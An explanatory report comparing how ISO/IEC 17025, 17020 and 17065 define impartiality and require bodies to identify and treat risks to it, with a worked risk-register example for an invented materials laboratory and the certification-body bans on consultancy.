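# Impartiality requirements and impartiality risk analysis in ISO/IEC 17025, 17020 and 17065, and their fit to frontier AI evaluators

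## What the three standards cover and what they mean by impartiality

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing and calibration laboratories, ISO/IEC 17020 to inspection bodies, and ISO/IEC 17065 to bodies that certify products, processes and services. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish these international standards jointly. All three contain requirements on competence, consistent operation and impartiality. Impartiality matters because a skilled checker is of little use if the result depends on who is paying. Manufacturers commonly choose and pay the bodies that check them, and some run the laboratory themselves. Banning every such tie would leave few bodies to do the work, so the standards mostly set out how a body must handle its ties.

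### From the manufacturer to the accreditation body

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements, though the result can also be negative. A passenger lift shows how the work is divided, although the division differs from country to country. The manufacturer designs and builds the lift to a set of safety requirements. A laboratory tests components such as the safety gear, which grips the guide rails if the car descends too fast, and reports its measurements. A certification body reviews the evidence on that model of safety gear, decides whether it meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a certificate. Once the lift is installed, an inspection body examines the installation and returns at intervals while the lift is in use.

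The building's owner cannot easily tell whether the laboratory, the certifier and the inspector are competent, or whether one of them has a reason to favour the manufacturer. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or the Irish National Accreditation Board (INAB), sends assessors to examine each organisation. If satisfied, it grants accreditation, which is formal recognition that the organisation is competent and impartial for a defined scope of work. The accreditation body's own authority can come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owners of certification schemes.

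Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and evaluate one another against it, with no disinterested authority above them in this system. This peer evaluation allows countries to accept each other's accredited results (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026). The organisation, known as Global ACI, began operating on 1 January 2026. It replaced the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which ran the recognition arrangement for testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which ran the one for certification. The lift laboratory and the lift certifier therefore now fall under one international arrangement instead of two. Regional groups of accreditation bodies still support the evaluations.

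### Testing, inspection, certification and the three parties

ISO/IEC 17000 defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A laboratory that pulls a lift rope until it snaps and records the force has tested the rope. Its report may add an opinion on whether the rope is good enough, but measurement is the core of the work. An inspector examines an object and determines whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. Inspectors also take measurements, so the two activities overlap, but inspection generally relies more on the examiner's judgement. ISO (2026) lists materials, products, installations, plants, processes, work procedures and services as things that can be inspected, at any stage from design to operation.

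Certification usually draws on testing or inspection and adds a formal decision. The contents list of *Konformitätsbewertung* (2026), the draft new edition of ISO/IEC 17065 from the German standards institute DIN, gives the order of the work. A client applies, and the certification body evaluates the product, reviews the findings, decides whether to certify it, issues the certificate, enters the product in a directory and then keeps it under surveillance.

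ISO/IEC 17000 also classifies these activities by who performs them. In a first-party activity, the provider of the object does the checking, as when a lift maker tests its own safety gear. The standard's examples of first parties include the object's designers, owners and advertisers, and investors in it. An outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is still carrying out a first-party activity. A second party is someone with a user interest in the object, such as a purchaser, a consumer organisation or a regulator that protects the public. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

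Independence here means only freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. The definition does not mention payment, and a note distinguishes the three labels from the parties to a contract. A certifier that earns most of its income from one lift maker can therefore count as a third party, as long as the lift maker does not control it. The vocabulary does not specify when heavy dependence on one customer becomes control. The certifier must still deal with the income as a possible risk to its impartiality.

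The three standards are open to different kinds of organisation. Certification is by definition a third-party activity, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), the European version of the same draft, repeats this in its scope. A manufacturer therefore cannot set up a department to certify its own products under ISO/IEC 17065. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to every organisation that performs laboratory activities, regardless of staff numbers. ISO/IEC 17020 is open to both outside inspection bodies and in-house units, and sorts them into types by their independence.

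### Impartiality and independence

*General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (ISO/IEC 17025:2017) defines impartiality as "presence of objectivity" and explains the definition in two notes. According to Note 1, objectivity means that conflicts of interest do not exist, or have been resolved so that they do not adversely influence the laboratory's later activities. A laboratory can therefore have conflicts of interest and still be impartial, provided it has resolved them in this way. Note 2 lists nine other terms that help to convey the idea, including neutrality, fairness, detachment and freedom from bias.

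There used to be a tenth. CASCO, the ISO committee that writes these standards, took the definition from ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, and made two changes. It put "the laboratory" where the older text had "the certification body", and it deleted the word "independence" from the list. The wording for inspection bodies has the word in first place, as one can see in NIST's *Impartiality*, an entry in a lexicon kept by the US standards institute. (The entry cites ISO/IEC 17025:2017 as its source, apparently by mistake, since the text refers to an inspection body.)

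The standard records the deletion without giving a reason, but its scope suggests one. A lift maker's own test laboratory answers to the company's management, so it is not free from the provider's authority and therefore not independent of the provider in the sense of ISO/IEC 17000. If impartiality included independence, such a laboratory could never satisfy the impartiality clause, and no accreditation body could accredit it. Without the word, the laboratory can qualify by showing that its parent's interests do not distort its results. The deletion removed no duty, because the list only illustrates the term, but it did remove a ground on which an assessor might have argued that an in-house laboratory is inherently partial.

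This explanation does not by itself show why ISO/IEC 17020 kept "independence" in its wording for inspection bodies, since that standard has also long covered in-house units. The likely reason is that ISO/IEC 17020 has separate categories that let any client see a body's degree of independence. ISO/IEC 17025 has no such categories, so if its definition had kept the word, assessors would have found no guidance elsewhere in the standard on how to treat a laboratory that lacks independence.

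In 2020 the second edition of ISO/IEC 17000, the general vocabulary, also introduced separate entries for impartiality and independence. It defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome of the assessment and independence as freedom from control. Under these definitions, an in-house laboratory can be impartial without being independent, and an inspector whom no manufacturer controls may still be biased by friendship or a grudge.

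### Where the common wording comes from

The impartiality clauses of the three standards resemble one another because CASCO designed them to. The committee dates from 1970, according to ISO, and reports to the ISO Council. It writes standards but does not assess anyone, according to the Japanese Standards Association's briefing *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026). In 2001 the Council asked CASCO to prepare common elements for future standards on conformity assessment. CASCO gave the task to its Working Group 23, which chose elements including impartiality, confidentiality, complaints and appeals, disclosure of information, and management systems.

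The result for impartiality was ISO's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/PAS 17001, 2005). PAS stands for "publicly available specification". A PAS needs approval from only a little over half of the parent committee's members, whereas a full International Standard needs 75% of the national bodies voting. ISO meant the document for the people drafting later standards, not for laboratories or certifiers to apply, and expected to withdraw it after three years, once those standards had incorporated its contents.

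ISO/PAS 17001:2005 was divided into obligatory clauses, recommended clauses and suggestions. Drafters had to include the obligatory clauses in every new standard that dealt with impartiality, changing them only to use more specific terms, and a working group that left one out had to justify the omission. Drafters could adapt or omit the recommended clauses. The obligatory clauses require a body to act impartially, to prevent commercial or financial pressure from compromising its impartiality, and to have the commitment of its top management. The body must also identify risks to its impartiality on an ongoing basis and be able to show how it eliminates or minimises them. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025:2017 repeats these requirements almost word for word, with "laboratory" in place of "body".

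Two of the better-known safeguards were only recommended: a mechanism that gives outside interests a balanced say in matters of impartiality, and a ban on offering a customer design or consultancy services for the same object that the body assesses for them. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025 contains neither. ISO/IEC 17065 has a mechanism for outside interests, usually an impartiality committee. Much of the difference between today's standards comes from this 2005 decision to require the risk analysis in every standard and let each working group decide how much more to add.

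The 2005 document also counted independence from anyone with an interest in the result as a component of impartiality, which it defined as the "actual and perceived presence of objectivity". The laboratory standard's 2017 definition mentions neither independence nor perception. But the obligatory clauses of the 2005 document had never required independence, so removing it brought the definition closer to what drafters had to require.

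### Editions in force and the safeguards in each

Standards.ie's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2017) lists the third edition of ISO/IEC 17025, published in November 2017, as current. JSA's July 2026 briefing on CASCO's recent and pending revisions does not include ISO/IEC 17025. This omission makes a new edition unlikely in the near future, though it does not confirm that none is planned.

The third edition of ISO/IEC 17020, published in March 2026, replaced independence types A, B and C with two types, A and non-A. According to the *Update on the Revision of ISO/IEC 17020* (2025) from NATA, the Australian accreditation body, CASCO asked its members in 2022 whether the 2012 edition needed revision, and they reported practical problems and wanted it aligned with newer standards in the series, including ISO/IEC 17025. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 transition arrangements* gives the publication date as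 27 March and describes a three-year transition agreed by ILAC (now Global ACI), by the end of which accreditation bodies worldwide must have reassessed inspection bodies against the new text. INAB's *Transition Requirements for Inspection Bodies to ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026) gives the publication date as 30 March and sets the deadline at 30 March 2029, when INAB will withdraw any accreditation still based on the 2012 edition. Until then, a client may find inspection bodies accredited under either edition and should ask which one a "Type" on a certificate refers to.

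The current edition of ISO/IEC 17065 dates from 2012, and a new one is close. The revision began as a short amendment, and iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/oprA1:2025* (2025) includes a seven-page draft of it. JSA reports that CASCO's members then voted to publish a consolidated new edition instead. On 10 July 2026 the text was waiting for its final ballot. DIN (2026) released the final draft in Germany on 28 August, with a public enquiry open until 28 October. Although this will be a new edition, JSA describes the revision as limited to adopting the terms of ISO/IEC 17000:2020, updating references and aligning the text with the current common elements, which replaces one clause, 8.8, in the part on management systems. DIN's contents list still includes the clauses on managing impartiality (4.2) and on the mechanism for safeguarding it (5.2).

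CASCO is extending the same framework to AI by developing ISO/IEC 42007 with the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The document will give guidance on building conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. According to JSA, these schemes may combine product certification with certification of the developer's management system.

| | ISO/IEC 17025 | ISO/IEC 17020 | ISO/IEC 17065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | Testing and calibration laboratories | Inspection bodies | Bodies certifying products, processes and services |
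| Edition in force | 2017 | 2026 (transition from 2012 edition until March 2029) | 2012 (new edition in final draft) |
| Open to in-house bodies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Analysis of risks to impartiality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impartiality committee or equivalent mechanism | No | No | Yes |
| Independence types | No | Yes | No |

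## How a body must identify and treat risks to its impartiality

The lift laboratory, the lift certifier and the lift inspector must each keep looking for ties and pressures that could bias their results, and be able to show what they have done about the ones they find. The three standards differ mainly in their rules on staff pay, staff declarations and who else can see the analysis.

### The clauses compared

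Accredia (2022), the Italian accreditation body, reprints clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025 in its recommendations on assessing laboratories. Clauses 4.1.1 to 4.1.3 contain the general duties from the 2005 drafting template. The laboratory must work impartially and have a structure that protects its impartiality, its management must commit to impartiality, and it must resist commercial and financial pressure. Clause 4.1.4 requires the laboratory to look for risks on an ongoing basis, including in its activities, its relationships and the relationships of its personnel, but notes that such a relationship does not necessarily create a risk. If one does, clause 4.1.5 requires the laboratory to be able to show how it treats that risk.

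NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018) rates clauses 4.1.4 and 4.1.5 as new and the other three clauses in 4.1 as editorial changes. The 2005 edition already required laboratories to resist undue pressure, and the 2017 edition also requires them to look for it.

Clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 17065 repeats these duties for certification bodies and adds others. The body must make its account of how it treats risks available to its impartiality committee or equivalent mechanism. Under the ISO/IEC text of 4.2.7, it must also ensure that the activities of separate companies with which it has relationships do not compromise its certification work. The rest of the clause appears in a checklist that the US Department of Agriculture uses for certification bodies (USDA, 2019). Clause 4.2.11 requires a body to respond when it becomes aware of risks that arise from the actions of other people or organisations.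 Clause 4.2 also bars some activities however well the body might manage the risk.

NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) gives the new text for inspection bodies, which replaces "risks" with "threats". An inspection body must monitor its activities and relationships, including those of its personnel, to identify threats on an ongoing basis (4.1.3). It must eliminate or minimise the effect of any threat it finds "so that the impartiality is not compromised", and demonstrate how it does so (4.1.4). It must also have a structure that safeguards impartiality (4.1.6), and clause 4.1.7 adds a rule on pay.

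NATA rates all of these changes as editorial. ANSI's *2026 Revision of ISO/IEC 17020*, from the American standards institute whose accreditation board, ANAB, accredits inspection bodies, describes the new edition as strengthening expectations on identifying, managing and documenting risks. The text of the clauses mostly supports NATA. The one phrase that might matter is "so that the impartiality is not compromised". A laboratory that has reduced a risk as far as it can might argue that it has minimised it, however much remains, but an inspection body must do more if the remaining risk could still sway its findings. The difference is small in practice, because clause 4.1.3 of ISO/IEC 17025 already forbids a laboratory to let any pressure compromise its impartiality.

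| | ISO/IEC 17025:2017 | ISO/IEC 17065:2012 | ISO/IEC 17020:2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Ongoing; covers activities, relationships and staff relationships (4.1.4) | The same (4.2.3), plus related companies (4.2.7) and actions of others (4.2.11) | Ongoing monitoring of activities and relationships, including those of staff (4.1.3) |
| Treating risks | Be able to demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises them (4.1.5) | The same, and make this available to the impartiality mechanism (4.2.4) | Eliminate or minimise the effect so that impartiality is not compromised, and demonstrate how (4.1.4) |
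| Staff | Must act impartially (6.2.1) | Must act impartially (4.2.12) and declare their ties (6.1.3) | Must act impartially (4.1.7) |
| Pay | No separate rule | No separate rule, but the ISO/IEC 17020 rule covers inspections it carries out | Pay must not influence results (4.1.7) |
| Register or scoring method | None required | None required | None in the impartiality clauses |

### What a body has to write down

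ISO/IEC 17025 explicitly lets laboratories choose how to manage risk. A note to clause 8.5.2, quoted in *Risk in ISO/IEC 17025:2017* by the Canadian laboratory accreditation association CALA, requires neither formal risk management methods nor a written process. The note, which INNOLAB magazine quotes at greater length, also lets laboratories decide whether to develop a more extensive methodology than the standard requires.

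ANSI reads the note to clause 8.5 as covering impartiality, although the clause deals with risks to laboratory work in general. ANSI counts risks to impartiality among those the laboratory must consider, and finds no requirement for a formal approach or a documented process. A note in the impartiality clause of ISO/IEC 17065 says explicitly that identifying risks does not imply a risk assessment of the kind described in ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on risk management. The impartiality clauses of ISO/IEC 17020:2026 do not mention a risk register or a risk score.

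A body still needs a written record, because it has to demonstrate what it did. Accredia requires laboratories to identify their risks and analyse how they deal with them, even if they only test and calibrate. Such a laboratory may conclude that its risk is minimal or absent, but only after doing the analysis. Accredia looks for the evidence in the records of the management review, the periodic meeting at which managers examine how their system is working. A small laboratory could therefore probably satisfy the requirement with a page of minutes, if they record which ties it considered and what it decided about each.

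Certification bodies must document more. According to the text that USDA reproduces, everyone involved in certification must sign a commitment to declare past and present associations with the suppliers, designers or developers of what they will evaluate. The body must use these declarations when it identifies risks to its impartiality. If it sends testing to a laboratory that is not independent, such as the client's own, it must keep records that justify confidence in the results. It must review its management system at least once a year, using feedback from the impartiality mechanism, and keep records of the review. A body that runs its management system under ISO 9001 can meet the review requirements through that system instead. If outsiders ask, the body must also describe how it obtains financial support and give general information on its fees.

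The standards thus require a result but leave the method open. *Risk management approach for testing and calibration laboratories* (Santana and Loureiro, 2022) notes that ISO/IEC 17025 introduced risk-based thinking without setting out procedures for it, and draws those procedures from established risk management models. Many organisations use a risk register, a table with one row for each risk and columns for its source, assessment, treatment, remaining risk and next review date. The three impartiality clauses do not prohibit a register, and it is a convenient way for a body to meet its duty to demonstrate how it treats those risks.

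### Listing the ties and naming their source

The analysis begins with a list of everything the organisation does, including work outside its accredited scope. For example, the owner of a calibration laboratory might also make, sell or repair the instruments that the laboratory calibrates. Another company might run a testing laboratory and also design pollution-control equipment. Accredia compares a laboratory's list with its company registration, statutes and website, and the laboratory can do the same before the assessor arrives. The list also includes some ordinary activities, such as sampling. A laboratory that collects its own samples must consider the risk to its impartiality, because the choice of sample strongly affects the result.

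The body next considers its own ties to owners, sister companies, large customers, landlords and sales agents. It then has to ask its staff about second jobs, previous employers, relatives and investments. A certifier gets this information from the signed declarations. A laboratory has no equivalent clause, so it must find its own way to ask, such as a short form that everyone completes each year.

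A note in ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17065 lists nine possible sources of a relationship that threatens impartiality. The list ends in "etc.", and a body may group its risks differently. It is useful as a prompt because people tend to think of money and family and forget shared premises or a sales agent. Accredia's recommendations describe 40 situations in laboratories and state whether each is acceptable. They include a case for most of the nine sources, although Accredia does not arrange them by source.

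| Source | Example | Accredia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The laboratory's owner is also its main customer | Acceptable, with a risk assessment of the company structure |
| Governance | Another company in the group repairs instruments that the laboratory calibrates | Acceptable, with a risk analysis and separate, independent staff |
| Management | The head of an in-house laboratory reports to the production manager | Not acceptable |
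| Personnel | The tester, or an acquaintance, owns the sample | Acceptable if staff do not know whose it is, where possible, and the risk assessment covers it |
| Shared resources | A testing laboratory uses the customer's equipment | Not acceptable |
| Finances | A few customers bring in significant revenue | Acceptable, with a risk analysis |
| Contracts | An outside firm takes the samples | Acceptable in voluntary work, with a risk analysis |
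| Marketing | An intermediary sells the accredited tests | Acceptable, with a risk analysis and a contract that stops the intermediary from using the accreditation as its own |
| Commissions | A consultant earns a fee for each customer referred | No case |

### Judging how a tie could cause bias

A body may have a tie that does not threaten its impartiality. For example, a laboratory may rent its building from a customer at the market rate on a ten-year lease, with neither side having much power over the other. To judge a tie, the body has to explain how the tie could change a result. The 2005 ISO/IEC drafting template lists six kinds of threat to help with this, most of which also appear in financial auditors' ethics codes. The requirement clauses do not require a body to classify its risks by type, but Accredia uses similar labels in its table.

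Self-interest is present when the body, or someone working for it, stands to gain or lose by the result. The template's examples are overdependence on one contract or its fees, and fear of losing the customer or one's job. Self-review arises when a body evaluates its own earlier work, such as a design or its consultants' advice. Familiarity arises when checkers know a customer so well that they trust it when they should ask for evidence. The template adds that familiarity is harder to manage in laboratories and product certification, because few people have the very specific expertise the work needs. Intimidation covers threats from a client or another interested party, and the fear of threats nobody has made.

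Two further types are less common. Advocacy means that the body takes sides in a dispute involving one of its customers. Competition can arise when a certifier hires a technical expert who competes with the company under assessment.

One relationship can involve several of these threats. If a customer provides a large share of a laboratory's income, the laboratory has an interest in pleasing it. The customer can also intimidate the laboratory by mentioning that it has asked another laboratory for a quote. If the work has continued for years, the staff on both sides probably know each other well.

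Separating the types of risk is useful because they call for different remedies. The template suggests rotating staff among customers periodically to reduce familiarity. Rotation would do little for a laboratory that could not survive the loss of one customer, since every analyst would have the same worry about their job. The usual remedy for self-review is to give the work to someone who had no part in the earlier work. Intimidation calls for a manager who can refuse the customer without being punished, and for a record of the attempt.

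### Eliminating, minimising and reviewing

The standards allow a body to eliminate a risk or minimise it. A body eliminates a risk by ending the tie or stopping the activity. To minimise a risk, it keeps the tie but makes it less likely to affect a result, or makes any effect easier to catch. Accredia accepts 28 of its 40 situations with conditions, at least outside regulated work, and rejects 12. The most common condition is a risk analysis, often with a practical control such as separate staff, sample codes or supervision.

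The situations Accredia rejects show where it thinks procedures are not enough. Some are failures to do the analysis or keep it current. In others, the person responsible for the test reports to the person responsible for the product, or one person does both jobs. For example, Accredia does not accept an in-house laboratory manager who also works in the department that produces the samples. Written procedures would not remove that manager's incentive to pass the samples. Accredia is also stricter where the law requires the test. It accepts an in-house laboratory that assesses the risk from its position within the company, but not for work under the EU's construction products regulation.

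Some risk usually remains after treatment, and a good risk register describes it. None of the impartiality clauses uses the term "residual risk", but a body that has only minimised a risk needs to know how much is left before it can claim that it is still impartial. The wording of ISO/IEC 17020:2026 makes this more pressing.

"On an ongoing basis" sets no fixed interval, so the body has to decide what will prompt it to update its risk analysis. Accredia describes a laboratory that changes its corporate structure, for instance through a merger, but does not update its analysis because the employees are the same. This is not acceptable, since the new owner may be a customer. New customers and new activities should also prompt an update. The management review is a further chance to catch changes that nobody noticed at the time, such as a customer's share of revenue rising from 15% to 35% over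 four years.

### The rule on inspectors' pay

Of the three standards, only ISO/IEC 17020:2026 has its own rule on pay. Clause 4.1.7 prohibits paying personnel involved in inspection "in a way that influences the results of inspections". NATA traces the rule to clauses 6.1.11 and 6.1.12 of the 2012 edition and finds that the requirement has not changed.

The rule concerns the effect of a pay scheme and does not list specific schemes. A bonus for every lift that passes would plainly break it, and so would a bonus for every defect found, because inspectors could then profit from inventing defects. Payment per inspection is harder to judge. It favours neither verdict, but it rewards speed, and a hurried inspector is more likely to miss a defect than to report one that does not exist. A body that pays this way would have to show that its results do not suffer, perhaps by re-inspecting a sample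 of lifts.

One plausible reason for a separate rule on inspectors' pay is that inspectors rely on professional judgement. A laboratory's tensile test leaves a number and a broken specimen, but an inspector's finding that a weld is "satisfactory" may leave little to recheck. ISO/IEC 17025 covers pay through its general clauses on financial pressure and impartial staff. The note to its risk clause also mentions sales commissions and other inducements for referring new customers.

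The pay rule applies to certification bodies indirectly. ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certification body that carries out inspections to meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17020, which always include the impartiality requirements for evaluation staff. The pay rule therefore covers the body's inspectors. It does not cover the people who review the evaluation and decide on the certificate, although they must act impartially and sign a commitment to be independent of commercial interests.

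No clause forbids the body itself to take money from those it checks. Accredia (2020), in similar recommendations on certifying management systems, acknowledges that a certification body's clients are both its source of income and a potential threat to its impartiality, for example when it has only a few clients. Accredia's laboratory recommendations set no maximum share of revenue from one customer, so the laboratory has to judge when that share threatens its impartiality.

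### An invented materials laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory with 12 employees tests metals and welds. It earns 40% of its revenue from one client, a maker of pressure vessels, and one of its analysts is married to an engineer at that company. Its manager receives a yearly bonus that depends on how many clients stay. The laboratory is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 and decides to keep a register that scores its impartiality risks.

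It uses the formula in training slides on ISO/IEC 17025 from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which risk is the likelihood of an adverse event multiplied by its impact:

R = L × S

Here L is likelihood and S is severity, each on a scale from 1 to 5 whose steps the laboratory has to define itself. For likelihood, it chooses 1 for "hardly conceivable", 2 for "unlikely", 3 for "possible", 4 for "likely" and 5 for "almost certain". For severity, 1 means that no reader of the report would be misled, 2 means unclear wording, 3 means a slanted report whose data would still let a competent reader see the problem, 4 means a wrong pass that the laboratory's records would reveal, and 5 means a wrong pass that they would not reveal.

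The manager's bonus is a self-interest threat arising from pay. The manager never handles specimens but decides whether to grant a retest and helps word the comments in reports. The laboratory thinks the bonus will almost certainly bias some of these decisions, so it rates likelihood as 5. It rates severity as 3 because the measurements would still be in the report. The score is 5 × 3 = 15.

The large client creates a self-interest threat and a possible intimidation threat. It could press the laboratory to repeat a failed test until a specimen passes, then report only the pass. The laboratory rates the likelihood as possible (3). It rates the severity as 4 because the discarded results would remain in its files. Multiplying the two gives a score of 12.

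The marriage creates a familiarity threat. It also creates some self-interest threat, because a failed batch could harm the household's income. The analyst would have to falsify a reading, which the laboratory considers unlikely, so it rates likelihood at 2. It rates severity at 5 because the analyst often works alone and a false reading entered at the machine would leave no trace. The risk score is 2 × 5 = 10.

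The laboratory then eliminates the risk by ending the retention bonus and raising the manager's salary. Likelihood drops to 1 and the score to 3. The score cannot drop to zero because the scale begins at 1, so the register still shows a small risk, and the laboratory should write "eliminated" beside it.

The laboratory cannot give up the client's 40% within a year without layoffs. Instead, it requires a written technical reason for every retest, has a colleague who does not deal with the client approve it, and starts looking for other customers. Likelihood falls to 2 and the score to 8. Ending the bonus contributes to this reduction, because the manager had the most to lose if the largest client left. Such links are easy to miss when a register lists risks in separate rows.

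Sample codes would normally reduce the risk from the analyst's marriage, but in this laboratory anyone can recognise a pressure-vessel weld and guess where it came from. The analyst therefore stops working on the client's samples, which lowers the likelihood to 1 and the score to 5. This is difficult to arrange because those samples are 40% of the business and only 11 colleagues can take them over.

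If the organisation were an inspection body and the manager took part in inspections, the retention bonus might also breach the pay rule. A certification body would have to make its account of all three treatments available to its impartiality committee.

### The same judgements on another scale

The scale from 1 to 5 implies that a severity of 4 is exactly twice as bad as a severity of 2. Nothing in the laboratory's definitions supports this, and someone could reasonably object that an undetectable wrong pass on a pressure vessel is far worse than a slanted comment. Suppose the laboratory keeps all its judgements and lets severity double at each step, so that the five levels count as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

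R = L × 2^(S − 1)

| Risk | Before, 1 to 5 scale | After, 1 to 5 scale | Before, doubling scale | After, doubling scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's retention bonus | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Client with 40% of revenue | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| Analyst married to client's engineer | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 1 × 16 = 16 |

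The doubling scale reverses the ranking of the risks before treatment. The marriage moves from last to first and the bonus from first to last, although nobody has changed their mind about any fact. After treatment, the large client is the worst remaining risk on the original scale but ties with the marriage on the doubling scale.

This can affect what the laboratory does, because many registers require treatment for any risk that reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 12 on the original scale, the laboratory would deal with the bonus and the client but not reassign the analyst. With a threshold of 24 on the doubling scale, it would reassign the analyst and keep paying the bonus. ISO/IEC 17025 permits either scale. A laboratory could choose its scale in order to keep the bonus, or reach the same result in good faith by copying a template from the internet.

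The ranking is unstable here because the most likely risk is also the least severe. A risk that is both more likely and more severe than another ranks higher on any scale that gives higher numbers to higher levels. A treatment that lowers likelihood without changing severity lowers the score on every such scale. A laboratory can therefore use its register to show consistently that a treatment was meant to help, as long as it uses the same scale for both entries. Two laboratories' totals can be meaningfully compared only if both use the same scale and apply it in the same way.

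The laboratory's managers also chose the numbers themselves, and they have an interest in low scores. They had no count of past incidents to work from, because undetected bias never enters the records. Experiments that vary who pays the checker provide better evidence of money's influence, but a particular laboratory cannot use them to determine whether its likelihood score should be 2 or 3.

The treatment column is therefore the most useful one for an assessor, whether or not they can overrule such a judgement. The assessor can check the worksheets to see whether the married analyst has tested any of the client's welds since the reassignment, and ask to see the written reason for each retest.

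## Barred activities and the impartiality committee in ISO/IEC 17065

The materials laboratory could keep its largest client and its married analyst because ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory manage such ties. ISO/IEC 17065 gives a certification body less freedom. It bans some ties outright and gives outside interests a say in how the body manages the rest.

### What a certification body may not do

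Under clause 4.2.6, a certification body may not design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain a product that it certifies. The clause sets similar bans for certified processes and services, and forbids the body to offer or provide consultancy to its clients. If a certification scheme requires an evaluation of the client's management system, the body also may not advise on that system or carry out the client's internal audits.

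Most of these bans prevent self-review. The ban on distribution mainly addresses self-interest, because a distributor earns money on every sale and may be unable to sell a model that fails.

The bans also apply to every other part of the same legal entity and to any entity under the certification body's organisational control. Under clause 7.6.4, a certification body has that control if it owns all or most of the other entity, holds a majority on its board, or has documented authority over it within a network of companies linked by common ownership or board control. The lift certifier therefore cannot avoid the ban by moving a design business into another part of the company or into a subsidiary.

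Control here runs downwards from the certification body, so the definition usually leaves out parent and sister companies, which clauses 4.2.7 and 4.2.8 cover. Suppose a holding company owns both the lift certifier and a firm that designs safety gear. The design firm can stay in business, but the certifier's managers, reviewers and decision-makers may not be involved in its activities, and the design firm's staff may not take part in the certifier's management, reviews or decisions. The holding company would still profit from both firms, and the certifier must ensure that this does not compromise its work.

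A lift maker's wholly owned subsidiary would hardly qualify to certify the maker's lifts, because ISO/IEC defines a certification body as a third party. Clause 4.2.8 alone might allow the arrangement, since it separates the two companies' people but does not mention ownership.

The ban on manufacturing also has a gap, because it refers only to "the certified product". Read literally, it would let a certifier make safety gear, leave it uncertified and certify its competitors' gear. The certifier would then have an obvious reason to fail them. It would have to treat this as a risk to its impartiality, and it is hard to see how it could reduce the risk enough.

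A note to clause 4.2.6 allows a certification body to use, install and maintain certified products that it needs for its own operations, so a lift certifier may maintain the certified lift in its own building.

USDA and IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), which comes from another US accreditation body, reproduce these clauses with the same numbers:

| Clause | Who must comply | What they may not do |
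|---|---|---|
| 4.2.6 a–c | The certification body, the rest of its legal entity and entities it controls | Design, make, install, distribute or maintain the certified product, or do the equivalent for a process or service |
| 4.2.6 d | The same | Offer or provide consultancy to clients |
| 4.2.6 e | The same | Advise on a client's management system or audit it internally, if the scheme requires its evaluation |
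| 4.2.8 | Managers, reviewers and decision-makers of the body; staff of a related company that makes the product or gives consultancy | Work on the other side |
| 4.2.9 | The certification body | Link its marketing to a consultancy |
| 4.2.10 | Individual reviewers and decision-makers | Handle a product on which they gave consultancy, until a waiting period ends |
| 7.5.1 and 7.6.2 | Individual reviewers and decision-makers | Handle a product that they helped to evaluate |

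### What counts as consultancy

Clause 3.2 of ISO/IEC 17065 defines consultancy more narrowly than everyday use does, as participation in designing, manufacturing, installing, maintaining or distributing a product that has a certificate or is to receive one. A public course on the lift safety standard probably falls outside this definition, because the lecturer takes no part in designing a particular lift. An engineer who redesigns a client's brake as a favour has still given consultancy, because the definition does not depend on payment.

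Difficult cases tend to arise after a failed test. The note to clause 4.2.6 lets the certification body and its client exchange information, for example to explain findings or clarify a requirement. If a safety gear stops the lift car too abruptly, the certifier may tell the manufacturer which limit the gear exceeded and by how much. If the certifier's engineer adds that a softer spring would solve the problem, the engineer has started to design the product, and the certifier will later have to evaluate that idea. The definition of consultancy does not settle whether a remark such as "most manufacturers change the wedge angle" counts.

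A cautious certifier tells clients only what the requirement is and what it measured. Clients may find this frustrating, since the certifier's engineer often knows how to fix the problem. The rule leaves some of that knowledge unused, and small manufacturers without their own specialists lose the most.

Clause 4.2.9 bars a certification body from marketing its services together with those of another organization that provides consultancy, or suggesting that a particular consultant would make certification easier, faster or cheaper. ANAB's *PRODUCT CERTIFICATION ACCREDITATION PROGRAM*, a set of clarifications for certification bodies, treats even a hyperlink from a certifier's website to a consultant's as a breach, whether or not the two companies have any legal relationship. In its example of acceptable wording, the certifier tells clients to use a search engine.

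The strictness makes sense because a consultant who receives clients from a certifier has a reason to refer others in return. The certifier then has a reason to pass the consultant's designs, since repeated failures would end the arrangement.

### The waiting period for former consultants

The ban on consultancy applies to organisations, but engineers move between them. A certifier may hire someone who spent ten years designing safety gear, and may want to because few other people understand the product as well. Some reviewers work for the certifier only part-time. ANAB allows other organisations to employ them too, provided they meet the certifier's requirements on competence, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

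Clause 4.2.10 bars people from reviewing or deciding on a product for which they have provided consultancy until a waiting period has passed. The clause does not fix the length of this period. The certification scheme can set it, and otherwise the certification body chooses a period long enough to keep the review or decision impartial. Two years is a common choice, according to a note, but notes are not requirements, so a body that chose one year would not automatically be in breach.

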